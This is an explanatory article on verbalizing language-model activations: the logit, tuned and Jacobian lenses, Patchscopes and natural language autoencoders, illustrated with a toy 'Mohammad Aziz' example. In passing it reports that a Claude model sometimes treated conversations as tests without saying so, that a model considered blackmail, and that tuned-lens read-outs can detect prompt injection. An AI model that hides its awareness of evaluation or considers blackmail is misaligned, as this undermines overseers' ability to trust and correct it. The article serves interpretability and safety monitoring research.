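# Getting a language model to explain its own activations in words: methods and their limits

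## What is being explained, and what would make an explanation faithful

Activation explanation, which many papers call activation verbalization, is a group of techniques for translating a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes with, into words. It is part of interpretability research, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. People can't read activations directly, so these techniques use the model's own vocabulary or its ability to write sentences. The earliest, the logit lens of 2020, produces a ranked list of words. More recently, researchers have placed activations inside a prompt and had a model describe them, and have trained models to answer questions about them.

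Much of the interest comes from safety testing, because a model can compute something that never appears in its output. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, report that Anthropic used such a tool on its model Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found signs that the model sometimes took a conversation for a test without mentioning this in its output. The tool also produced plainly false statements about the input text. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, say people find such tools hard to trust because their descriptions can be incomplete or hallucinated.

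### One prompt through a transformer

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, built a dataset of invented people, including Mohammad Aziz from Pakistan. They gave a model the text "My name is Mohammad Aziz" and tried to use verbalization tools to read his country from the numbers inside the model.

The model is a transformer, the standard design for language models. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. In Llama-3.1-8B, the open model from Meta that Li and colleagues used for much of their work, each vector has 4,096 numbers. The vectors then go through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information from earlier token positions to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, which processes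 each position separately.

Each block adds its result to the vector it has read and leaves the old content in the sum. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream, and describe it as a channel through which all the layers communicate. For token position $i$ and layer $\ell$,

$$h_i^{\ell} = h_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell},$$

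where $a$ is what the attention block adds and $m$ is what the MLP block adds. After the last layer $L$, the unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the vector into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,h_i^{L}).$$

(This leaves out a normalization step.) After "My name is Mohammad Aziz", the likely next tokens would be something like "and" or a full stop. The model picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

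An activation, or hidden state, is the vector $h_i^{\ell}$ at one layer and one token position. This five-word sentence yields one for every combination of layer and position, and both affect what information an activation can contain. Information only flows forward through the text, so the activations at "My" contain nothing about Aziz. At the last token of his name, the activations in the first layers contain little beyond that token. Attention has to bring in "Mohammad" before an MLP block can add anything the model associates with the full name, such as a nationality.

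A person can't understand an activation just by looking at its 4,096 numbers, partly because no single number has a fixed meaning. If we apply any rotation $R$ to everything that the layers write into the residual stream, and replace each matrix $W$ that reads from it with $WR^{-1}$, every block still receives $WR^{-1}Rh = Wh$. The model behaves as before, although all the numbers in the stream have changed. Elhage and colleagues therefore say that the residual stream has no privileged basis. The numbers are also hard to interpret because many signals have to share them. A single MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so by the middle of a 50-layer model, about a hundred times as many neurons have written into the stream as it has dimensions.

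One reason to read these vectors with the model itself is that its unembedding already translates vectors into words at the last layer. Since every layer adds to the same stream, one can also apply the unembedding at earlier layers and see which words come out. In *Patchscopes*, Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) go further and argue that a model's fluency can be used to "translate" its hidden states into sentences. They contrast this with the linear probe, a simple classifier that reads one property from activations and requires a researcher to fix the possible answers in advance. Neither the unembedding nor the model's fluency guarantees a good translation. Training fits the unembedding only to the last layer's vectors, and a language model will produce some text for any vector. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues fed activations from a middle-to-late layer into a copy of the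 same model with no extra training, as if they were ordinary token vectors, it wrote nonsense.

Explaining an activation differs from labelling a neuron. To label a neuron, a researcher collects the texts that activate it most and has another model name what they have in common, so the label describes that one component across many texts. An activation explanation describes a single vector from one text, and the model that writes it receives the vector itself.

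### Where the word "Pakistan" can come from

Suppose a researcher takes the activation at the last token of "My name is Mohammad Aziz" and inserts it into a second run of a model, replacing the activation at x in the prompt "The country of origin for x". The second run continues with "Pakistan". Replacing an activation in one run with an activation from another is called patching. The target model is the one whose activations the researcher wants explained, and the verbalizer is the model that turns the activation into text. The verbalizer may be the target model itself, a trained copy of it or another model. The words around the inserted activation are the interpretation prompt.

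The mundane explanation of the answer is that the activation carried little besides the name, and that the verbalizer recovered "Mohammad Aziz" from it and guessed the country from its own knowledge of where people with such names tend to live. Recovering the input text from an activation and answering from that is usually called text inversion. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) gives it as one reason these tools are hard to evaluate, because a verbalizer that works this way can score as well as one that reads what the target model has worked out.

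On the more interesting explanation, the target model's own layers had already retrieved the country and written it into the residual stream, and the verbalizer read it there. Only then does the answer give what Li and colleagues call privileged information, meaning information that one can get by inspecting the model's internal states and not by prompting it. (By the letter of that definition the example barely qualifies, since anyone could ask the target model where Aziz is from. It stands in for things a model would not give on request.)

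Both routes give the same correct word for this name, so counting correct answers cannot distinguish them. The routes give different answers once the target model has learned something that the verbalizer has not. Li and colleagues therefore made a second dataset in which the people keep their names but exchange their attributes. One example record puts Mohammad Aziz in France. If the target has learned from that record, the answer "France" suggests that the verbalizer drew on the target's internal state, while "Pakistan" suggests that it relied on its own assumptions. The trained verbalizer in their experiments mostly gave the original countries.

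A model's learned knowledge is stored in its weights, the numbers that training sets, and enters an activation only if the layers retrieve it while processing the text. A model probably doesn't need to retrieve a country to process "My name is Mohammad Aziz". In a third dataset, where even the names and countries were made up, Li and colleagues confirmed that the target model could usually complete "x is from" correctly. This shows that the weights held the country, but not that the activation at the end of "My name is x" did. So when a verbalizer fails to name the country, it may have missed it, or the activation may not have contained it.

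### Decodable, used, correctly described

Even if the answer did come from the target model's state, one might make three different claims about it, and people often confuse them.

The weakest claim is that the country can be decoded from the activation, meaning that some procedure recovers it more often than chance would. How informative this is depends on the procedure, because a powerful one can supply some of the information itself. Ghandeharioun and colleagues note that the layers that run after patching can add information, so their method shows whether something "can be decoded" with the help of those layers, but not whether the vector stored all of it. A linear probe can add less information of its own, so its successes are easier to attribute to the activation.

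Claiming that the target model uses the information goes further than claiming that the activation contains it. Predicting "and" after "My name is Mohammad Aziz" doesn't require information about a country. The activation might still contain it, and replacing Pakistan with France there might not change the next-token probabilities. In "My name is Mohammad Aziz and I grew up in", the same replacement should change them a lot. The only way to tell whether the model uses the information is to change the activation and observe the output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with an apparent plan for a rhyme, and the model's rhyme changed in about half the attempts.

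An explanation can also misdescribe an activation even when the activation contains the relevant information and the model uses it. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a sentence may contain enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong about it. For example, a verbalizer might write "a cricketer from Lahore" whenever the activation represents someone as Pakistani. A reader who knew this pattern could infer the activation quite well from the sentence, even though the input text mentions neither cricket nor Lahore. Real explanations contain similar errors. For a text about a historical dynasty, the explanations that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied might name a king whom the text never mentions. A fluent claim that is false or has no basis in the activation is called a confabulation.

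A sentence can also be right by luck, as when the verbalizer guesses "Pakistan" and the target happens to have represented Pakistan. So evidence for one of these claims shouldn't count as evidence for the others, and it helps to check which of them a given paper has tested. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), for example, applies "faithful" to individual claims within an explanation and explicitly excludes whether the explanation describes the model's later computation.

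### Faithful and plausible

The standard use of "faithful" comes from work on explaining the decisions of language-processing systems. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. An explanation can have either without the other. The paper's example is a text generator trained on explanations written by people, which learns to produce plausible explanations, though nothing in its training makes them faithful to the model.

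The example carries over well to activations. If a target model has learned that Mohammad Aziz is French and represents him that way, "France" is the faithful explanation even though "Pakistan" is more plausible. Training can also push verbalizers towards plausibility. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained theirs on summaries written by another model, Claude Opus 4.5. The tidy style of those summaries persisted through all the later training, so it isn't evidence that an explanation is faithful.

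Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people's opinion of an explanation should play no part in testing whether it is faithful, because people who understood the model well enough to judge wouldn't need the explanation. They also reject usefulness as a test. They imagine a system that highlights random content words in the input when the model's answer is right, and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted content words and would make better decisions, even though every highlight would give a false account of how the model decided.

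They also propose asking how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs, rather than asking for a yes or no. Any explanation loses information by simplifying, so somebody will always find an input on which it goes wrong. Their proposal seems right for activation explanations, and there one can also judge each claim separately, since a description may get the topic right and the details wrong.

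Researchers can now obtain at least some correct answers to score faithfulness against, which Jacovi and Goldberg held to be impossible. Li and colleagues did so by training a target model on a planted fact, though the gap between weights and activations described above still applies. Without a planted fact, how easily a claim can be checked depends on what it is about. Anyone can check "the text mentions a king" by reading the text, but there is no such check for a claim about the model's state, such as "the model takes the speaker to be Pakistani". Even a bizarre claim is hard to rule out. When an explanation describes a baking recipe as a text about dogs, the forum post *how robust are natural language autoencoders* calls it implausible rather than false, because the description might still fit the underlying computation. Researchers therefore rely on indirect tests for claims about the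 model's state, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that such tests rest on different assumptions and can disagree across tasks and models.

### The methods and their settings

Every method requires the user or whoever trained the tool to make choices that affect the answer. The layer matters because the model may not yet have retrieved a fact in the early layers, while the last layers, according to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, shift towards representing the word the model is about to output. Reading every token position gives a verbalizer more information than reading one, but it also makes text inversion easier. Li and colleagues trained a model that recovered the input almost word for word from all positions, but only its rough structure from one. They also found that rewording the interpretation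 prompt without changing its meaning could lower accuracy, and that a wrong suggestion in the prompt could shift the answer towards it.

The table below gives the main methods. The three lenses produce words from the vocabulary, and the other methods produce sentences. In direct questioning, researchers add a steering vector (a direction that changes what the model does) to the activations and then ask the model what it notices. LatentQA trains a verbalizer on questions and answers about activations. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) extends this training to more varied tasks and calls the resulting verbalizers activation oracles. A natural language autoencoder pairs a verbalizer with a reconstructor, a second model meant to rebuild the activation from the text.

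| Method | What goes in | Training or fitting | What comes out | What the user chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | One activation | None | Ranked list of tokens | Layer, token position |
| Tuned lens | One activation | A linear map plus an offset for each layer | Ranked list of tokens | Layer, token position |
| Jacobian lens | One activation | None; one matrix per layer, averaged over a thousand prompts | Ranked list of tokens the model is disposed to produce, now or later | Layer, token position |
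| Patchscopes, SelfIE | An activation and an interpretation prompt | None if target and verbalizer are the same model; otherwise a map between the two | Free text | Layer to read, layer to patch into, token position, prompt |
| Direct questioning | A steering vector and a question | None | The model's own answer | Vector, layer, question |
| LatentQA, activation oracles | Activations from one or more positions and a question | The verbalizer, on questions with known answers; for oracles also on classification and on predicting nearby text | An answer in words | Layer, token positions, question |
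| Natural language autoencoder | One activation | The verbalizer and the reconstructor together | A free description | Token position; training fixes the layer and the prompt |

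## Reading an activation as a list of words: the logit lens and the tuned lens

The easiest way to turn an activation into words is to treat it as the output of the model's last layer. In the pseudonymous forum post *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist (2020) did this by applying the unembedding to activations from a language model's middle layers. This gave a ranking of the whole vocabulary for every layer and token position. nostalgebraist called the technique the logit lens because the unembedding's scores are usually called logits.

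### The procedure, with three numbers and four words

To apply the logit lens, one takes the activation $h_i^{\ell}$, normalizes it in the way the model normalizes its last vector just before the unembedding, multiplies by the unembedding and sorts the tokens by score:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_i^{\ell}) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_i^{\ell})\big).$$

The model computes its real output from $h_i^{L}$, which is $h_i^{\ell}$ plus everything the layers after $\ell$ add. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) therefore describes the logit lens as setting those additions to zero.

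Suppose a model has only three numbers in its residual stream and four words in its vocabulary. Its input is "My name is Mohammad Aziz and I grew up in", and halfway through its layers the activation at the last token is (1, 5, 7). A common form of normalization divides a vector by the root mean square of its numbers, which here is $\sqrt{(1+25+49)/3} = 5$. The result is (0.2, 1, 1.4). Each word has a row in the unembedding, and the word's score is the dot product of that row with the normalized activation. The row for "Pakistan" is (0, 1, 1), so its score is 0 × 0.2 + 1 × 1 + 1 × 1.4 = 2.4.

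| Word | Row of the unembedding | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | (0, 1, 1) | 2.4 | 55% |
| the | (1, 0, 1) | 1.6 | 25% |
| France | (0, 1, 0) | 1.0 | 13% |
| and | (2, 0, 0) | 0.4 | 7% |

So the logit lens ranks "Pakistan" first for this activation and "the" (as in "the north") second. A real model does the same calculation with thousands of numbers and tens of thousands of tokens.

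### Guesses forming in GPT-2

nostalgebraist tried this on the largest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's model of 2019, which has 48 layers, vectors of 1,600 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The text was part of the abstract of the paper that introduced GPT-3. In the first layers the top-ranked tokens were often nonsense. Then came words of the right part of speech or register, and after those came better guesses, many of them wrong but sensible. For "an aut", an early guess was "oreceptor", before the model settled on the correct "oregressive". For "model with 175", it was "million", although the text had "billion" and the model in the end predicted a comma. In most cases the token that the model would finally choose already ranked high by the middle layers, and nostalgebraist concluded that the later layers mostly refine a guess that the model has already formed.

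More surprisingly, the read-outs almost never resembled the input token. In GPT-2, the resemblance largely vanished after the first layer instead of gradually giving way to a resemblance to the next word. Yet the model can still copy rare words. nostalgebraist gave it a text that used the phrase "when people say plasma" and later repeated "when people say". GPT-2 correctly predicted "plasma", but the word ranked low in the read-outs until the last few layers. The model must have kept some record of it all along, and nostalgebraist found that the token was strikingly well preserved in the later layers' rankings at the first "plasma" in the text. The top of the list can therefore miss a word that the model has stored and will use. nostalgebraist chose the word "lens" because the method shows only some of what is going on.

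### Why it gives nonsense on other models

The logit lens worked poorly on several models other than GPT-2. In 2021 nostalgebraist found that it extracted little of use from GPT-Neo, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI, and that keeping the model's last layer in the calculation only partly helped. Belrose and colleagues had similar trouble with BLOOM and the smallest OPT, two other open models. In more than half the layers of these two models, the top-ranked token was often the input token, the opposite of the GPT-2 result.

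Ghandeharioun and colleagues compared methods of predicting the next token from intermediate activations in four models with 6 to 13 billion parameters, and every method did worse in the first ten layers. They had expected this because attention is still gathering context in those layers. But a poor prediction can also mean that the activation contains the answer in a form that the unembedding can't decode.

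The toy model shows how this happens. Suppose that its middle layers keep the same information but swap the first and third numbers, so that the activation is (7, 5, 1), and that a later layer swaps them back. The logit lens now gives "and" 60% and "Pakistan" 12%. The unembedding works with the last layer's coordinates, but earlier layers don't have to use them. nostalgebraist noticed this possibility and asked why it mostly doesn't happen in GPT-2. Part of the answer is that each layer adds to the stream, so a layer can leave a vector unchanged by adding nothing, whereas to rotate it, the layer would have to write the exact difference between the old vector and the rotated one. Another part is weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones. Another model may not share these tendencies to the same degree.

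To measure how far the coordinates drift, Belrose and colleagues compared which numbers vary together at each layer of Pythia 12B, another EleutherAI model. They found that the pattern changes steadily as layers get further apart, often with a sharp change at the last one. They also point out that what later layers add may be far from zero on average. The logit lens would then leave out a constant that the final normalization and the unembedding normally receive.

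The result is a lens that favours some words whatever the text. To measure this bias, Belrose and colleagues averaged the probability of each token $v$ over a large dataset, once for the model's final output, $p(v)$, and once for the read-out at layer $\ell$, $q_\ell(v)$. They then took the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q_\ell) = \sum_v p(v)\,\log_2\frac{p(v)}{q_\ell(v)},$$

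which is zero when the two agree and grows as $q_\ell$ gives too little probability to tokens that $p$ favours. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B it came to 4 to 5 bits. For comparison, the final outputs of the smallest Pythia model they mention, with 160 million parameters, differ from those of Pythia 12B by 0.0068 bits on the same measure.

This undermines the most natural reading of logit-lens outputs across layers, which is that the model revises its prediction as it processes evidence. If the lens underrates "the" at layer 10 in every text, we can predict, before seeing any text, that "the" will gain probability by the last layer. That gain is an effect of the lens and isn't evidence of what the model computed between those layers.

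### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues' remedy was to learn a correction for each layer. The tuned lens multiplies the activation by a matrix $A_\ell$, adds an offset $b_\ell$, and then applies the ordinary logit lens:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h + b_\ell).$$

A map that consists of a matrix plus an offset is called affine. *Tuned Lens*, the documentation of the accompanying code library, explains that the lens uses such a map because representations may be "rotated, shifted, or stretched from layer to layer". The matrix can undo rotation and stretching, and the offset can undo a shift. In the toy model, the matrix that swaps the first and third numbers turns (7, 5, 1) back into (1, 5, 7), and "Pakistan" returns to 55%.

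Nobody has to supply correct answers for the training. The model stays frozen, and for each layer the training looks for the $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ that bring the read-out as close as possible to the model's own final distribution over the next token:

$$\min_{A_\ell,\,b_\ell}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\,p_{\text{final}}\;\|\;\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h^{\ell})\,\big)\Big].$$

This is the same divergence as in the bias test, computed at each token position and averaged. Belrose and colleagues started every map at the identity, so each began as a plain logit lens, and trained for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each. Training a full set of maps for one model took under an hour on eight GPUs. Reusing the model's own unembedding also keeps the maps small. For the largest GPT-2, a matrix $A_\ell$ has about 2.6 million entries, while a new unembedding would need about 80 million per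 layer.

The tuned lens predicted the next token better than the logit lens at every depth in the Pythia models and in GPT-NeoX-20B, and it was much less biased. On a sample text in GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens gave nothing interpretable before layer 21, while the tuned lens gave plausible words. The maps also still work after the model is trained further. A set trained on LLaMA 13B worked on Vicuna 13B, a chat model built from it, and increased the prediction error by at most 0.3 bits per byte of text.

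Belrose and colleagues also tested whether the sequence of read-outs across layers could reveal a prompt injection, an inserted instruction meant to hijack the model. They scored detectors from 0.5 (chance) to 1 (perfect). On a sentiment task, two standard outlier detectors scored 1.00 with tuned-lens read-outs, against 0.78 and 0.61 with logit-lens read-outs. On an easy science quiz, the tuned-lens scores were 0.59 and 0.73. These results are good evidence that the tuned lens's correction recovers information, but weaker evidence that words are the best form for it, because a simpler detector that used untranslated activations from one middle layer did at least as well on eight of the nine tasks.

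### The state of the layer or the end of the computation

The map is trained to predict the token that the model will output, even if the layer's activation doesn't yet contain that information. Suppose that at an early layer the activation in the toy example contains the name Mohammad Aziz but no country. An affine map trained on enough text could learn that activations for such names tend to come before "Pakistan", and produce "Pakistan" from the name alone. A reader would wrongly conclude that the model had already retrieved the country at that layer, when the map had inferred it, much as a verbalizer does when it recovers a name and guesses the rest.

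*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a paper from Anthropic, reports a similar result in a large model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one example, the model had to work out "Mars" before it could answer "red". The logit lens showed "Mars" and then "red" in the upper layers. The tuned lens showed "red" from layer 38 onward, with "Mars" lower down the list, if at all. The researchers then compared the lenses on six sets of prompts, each with a known intermediate concept that appears in neither the input nor the output. The tuned lens recovered fewer of these concepts than the logit lens did, and almost none in the two sets where the next token was only a full stop or a line break.

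They also found that in roughly the first third of the network the matrix $A_\ell$ does almost nothing, and that the tuned lens predicts better there only because of the offset. Since the offset is the same for every text, it can improve the average score, for instance by making common words more likely, without revealing anything about the particular activation. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) reports that early layers rank frequent tokens highest as statistical guesses, which later layers then replace. When this pattern appears through a tuned lens, researchers have to rule out that the offset produced it.

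Belrose and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection. They argue that because the map is trained to match the model's own output and not the correct next word, training doesn't reward it for learning anything the model hasn't learned. They also checked that the lens relies on the same features as the model. When they removed directions from Pythia 410M's activations one at a time, the directions that most affected the tuned lens also tended to most affect the model's output (a rank correlation of 0.89).

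Both points seem right, but they address the slightly different worry that the map might draw on knowledge or features the model doesn't use. In the example above, the model certainly uses the name. Removing it would change both the read-out and the final answer, so the lens would pass the test even though "Pakistan" is the wrong description of that layer.

However, the tuned lens doesn't always match the model's final output, because an affine map can't reproduce everything that the remaining layers compute. The differences can be informative. Belrose and colleagues gave three models a classification task with wrongly labelled examples in the prompt. Read-outs from an early layer were more accurate than the final output, which had fallen to chance. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) reports a similar result for sequences from an artificial process whose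 true next-token probabilities are known. The tuned lens at intermediate layers came closer to those probabilities than the model's own output, even though it was trained to match that output. In both cases, the lens showed that the later layers made the prediction worse.

The tuned lens is the right tool for measuring how well the output can be predicted from layer 20. It is poorly suited to finding which intermediate steps layer 20 contains, because its training loss rewards predicting the final output. The comparison on Sonnet 4.5 comes from a paper that introduces a competing method, the Jacobian lens, but the choice of prompts is unlikely to explain the main finding, which follows directly from what the tuned lens is trained to do.

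### On current models

The raw logit lens remains poor in middle layers and useful in late ones. On the Mars prompt, it produced fragments such as "vah" and "valea" from Sonnet 4.5 below layer 58, but the Anthropic researchers still call it "a very useful tool" in the layers where it works. Researchers therefore tend to use it only in late layers. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between writing systems, used it only in the last ten layers, where pieces of romanized words were visible.

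A learned map helps some models more than others. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) reports that it raised decoding accuracy in the middle layers from 0.05–0.08 to 0.30–0.36. The map also revealed some intermediate computation, which suggests that a tuned lens can show more than outputs. For the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities*, a component in layer 5 decoded to "opposite", well before "worst" reached the top of the list in the last layers.

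*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports more mixed results for the tuned lens. The researchers scored how readily concepts could be read at each layer, in order to choose where to add a steering vector. For geographical concepts in a Qwen model, the score at layer 27 rose from 0.002 with the raw lens to 0.576 with the tuned lens. In Gemma-2, the tuned lens improved scores in the middle layers (from 0.260 to 0.698 at layer 22) but did not fix the last layer. Although the tuned lens predicted the output better, it was a worse guide to where to steer and remained useful only for geographical concepts. The paper attributes this to the raw lens measuring exactly what steering uses.

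The logit lens suits tasks in which every intermediate state is a word in the vocabulary. For example, *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) studies looped transformers, which run the same layers several times, and reads the probability of the correct intermediate state after each pass, with no extra training. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) uses the logit lens to find the point at which a model counting characters suppresses the right answer. *What do your logits know?* (2026) trains new tuned lenses, with all the settings used in 2023, for models that answer questions about images. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) applies both lenses to models of protein sequences, whose vocabulary is little more than the alphabet of amino acids. According to *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026), most existing logit-lens software is practical only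 for models below roughly 10 billion parameters.

Few researchers now treat a read-out as proof of what a model does. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, calls the logit lens correlational rather than causal. *PatchLens* (2026) explains that a ranking can mislead because later layers may overwrite the top token, and because information the model relies on may never reach the top.

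### What a list of single tokens leaves out

Even a perfect ranking would be a narrow description, because its entries are single tokens and many words consist of several. In one of the Anthropic tests, a model was considering blackmail, and the closest entries in a single-token list were "black" and "ext" (presumably the start of "extortion"). Readers have to recognize such fragments, which is easier if they already suspect the answer.

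A list also has no grammar. If the top entries for Mohammad Aziz were "Pakistan", "France" and "born", he might have been born in Pakistan and now live in France, or the reverse, or the model might represent both countries as possible birthplaces. Negation is also lost, since "not from France" and "from France" could both put "France" near the top. The probabilities rank the words but don't show how they relate. Ghandeharioun and colleagues, who treat both lenses as special cases of patching, give this lack of expressiveness as one reason to have a model describe its activations in sentences.

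## Reading what the model is disposed to say later: the Jacobian lens

The tuned lens tends to skip intermediate steps because it is trained to predict the output. In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which describes a lens that needs no such training, the Jacobian lens or J-lens. Like the tuned lens, the J-lens puts a matrix between the activation and the unembedding, but its matrix comes from measuring how small changes to a layer's activations affect the end of the network. The J-lens produces a list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to say, immediately or later in the text.

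### From a small change to a list of words

Suppose we add a vector to the activation $h_i^{\ell}$ and let the remaining layers run. This changes the last-layer vector at position $i$ and also those at later positions $j$, because attention carries information forward. If the added vector is small enough, each change is roughly that vector multiplied by a matrix of derivatives called the Jacobian. The entry in row $a$ and column $b$ is the rate at which the $a$th number of the last-layer vector changes as the $b$th number of the activation changes.

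Every pair of positions in every prompt has its own Jacobian. The J-lens averages them over all starting positions, over the same and all later positions, and over a thousand prompts of 128 tokens each:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,i,\;j\ge i,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_j^{L}}{\partial h_i^{\ell}}\right].$$

This gives one matrix per layer, which then works for any text. To read an activation, one multiplies it by the matrix and applies the usual normalization and unembedding:

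$$\mathrm{JLens}(h^{\ell}) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell\,h^{\ell})\big).$$

If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, the Jacobian lens is the same as the logit lens. Using the logit lens therefore amounts to assuming that a change in a middle layer reaches the last layer unaltered and has no effect on later positions.

Take the toy model again, at the end of "My name is Mohammad Aziz", with the activation (7, 5, 1). The logit lens gives "and" 60%. Suppose that this time "and" is the right prediction, because the remaining layers pass the vector on unchanged at this position. But attention also adds a copy of the vector to one later position, with the first and third numbers exchanged. The average of the two Jacobians, applied to the activation, is

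$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0&1\\0&1&0\\1&0&0\end{pmatrix}\right]\begin{pmatrix}7\\5\\1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}4\\5\\4\end{pmatrix}.$$

Normalization and the unembedding then give these probabilities:

| Word | Logit lens | J-lens |
|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | 12% | 33% |
| the | 18% | 27% |
| and | 60% | 27% |
| France | 10% | 13% |

The J-lens ranks "Pakistan" first, although the model is about to say "and", because this activation can lead it to say "Pakistan" later.

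The details of how the J-lens is computed seem to matter little. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues took derivatives of the second-to-last layer's output, because including the last layer sometimes added noisy tokens. Holding the attention patterns fixed, or taking medians instead of means, gave fairly similar results. Even ten prompts were enough for the J-lens to beat the logit lens and the tuned lens in their tests.

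### Why one prompt is not enough

A Jacobian from a single prompt mixes what an activation generally disposes the model to say with how the model uses that activation in that prompt. For example, to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to work out "spider" before it can answer "8". A small push towards "spider" should raise the score of "8" here, so the prompt's own Jacobian might translate the spider direction as "8". In most other texts, spiders have nothing to do with the number 8. Averaging Jacobians across contexts therefore preserves the effect that recurs, which is that the direction makes the word "spider" more likely. When the researchers applied the averaged lens to this prompt, "spider" did appear in the middle layers.

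The J-lens predicts the next token poorly, doing worse than even the logit lens through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues consider this an advantage because they want the intermediate steps. In all six sets of prompts with known intermediate concepts, the J-lens recovered more of the concepts than either older lens, though its lead over the logit lens was modest in two sets. The gain is greatest in the earlier middle layers. On the Mars prompt, for example, the J-lens gave "color" in those layers, while the logit lens gave only fragments.

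### Noise, concepts and the next token

The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to "Count to five and introspect deeply", and it output only the count. The read-outs contained "halfway" and "done", which appear in neither the prompt nor the output and seem to track progress through the task. "Thoughts" and "consciousness" were also near the top of the lists. In the last few layers, the lists switched to the next token.

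If we number the layers from 0 to 100, the lists in most read-outs are largely noise up to about layer 38. From there to about layer 92 they often name concepts, and after that they name the token the model is about to produce. When Claude Opus 4.5 had to complete "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the intermediate result 21 reached the top of the list at around layer 71. The next intermediate result, 42, followed about eight layers later, and the answer, 49, topped the list only in the final layers.

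The early layers may contain nothing the model could put into words, or the lens may fail there. Most of the evidence for the boundary comes from the J-lens itself, such as how sharply its scores favour a few words and how many tokens in a row a word stays at the top. One experiment avoids this problem. The researchers blended the input vectors of two countries in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", and measured whether the activation lay closer to the one for the first country or the second. In early layers, the activation's position followed the proportions of the blend. From about layer 38, it was usually close to one country or the other. So something does change at that depth, although early layers might still hold concepts in a form the lens can't decode.

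Even in the middle layers, it is easy to read too much into a word. After a model had read only "shark" in a list of animals, the read-out included "whale", "ocean" and "submarine". These words probably describe one idea together, and don't show that the model was representing whales specifically. A word can also appear because the prompt mentions it. When researchers told models to concentrate on a topic while copying an unrelated sentence, the topic usually appeared in the read-outs, but on most trials just mentioning the topic was enough to make it appear.

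A word's absence from the read-outs also doesn't show that the model lacks the information. When the model continued a passage with regular line breaks, it broke its own lines at about the right column, so it must have kept track of their length, but no numbers appeared in the read-outs. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared at many positions in the same passage.

### The J-space

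For each token $w$ in the vocabulary, the matrix $W_U J_\ell$ has one row, a direction $v_w$ that favours that token. There are more tokens than dimensions in the residual stream, so one can typically build any activation at all from these directions if one uses enough of them. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only a few at a time, with no negative weights. The J-space is the set of vectors that one can build in this way from at most $k$ directions:

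$$\mathcal{J}_k=\Big\{\sum_{w\in S}c_w v_w \;:\; |S|\le k,\; c_w\ge 0\Big\}.$$

To measure how much of an activation lies in the J-space, an algorithm searches for the $k$ directions and weights that reconstruct it most closely. With $k$ at about 25, this part accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the activations beyond what random directions would explain. A J-lens list therefore describes a small part of the activation. When the researchers split activations into sparse autoencoder features, the features outside the J-space mostly represented syntax and bookkeeping, such as the first digit of a page range in a citation.

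The paper calls the choice of $k$ "somewhat arbitrary". The figure of 25 is a number of directions, not ideas, and is typically how many one can add before the next helps no more than a random direction would. In lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words read so far appeared near the top of the read-outs across all the middle layers combined, and only one or two at a single layer. In lists from one category, nearly all 80 words appeared by the time the model had read the first few, including words it had not yet read.

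### What the commentators accepted and disputed

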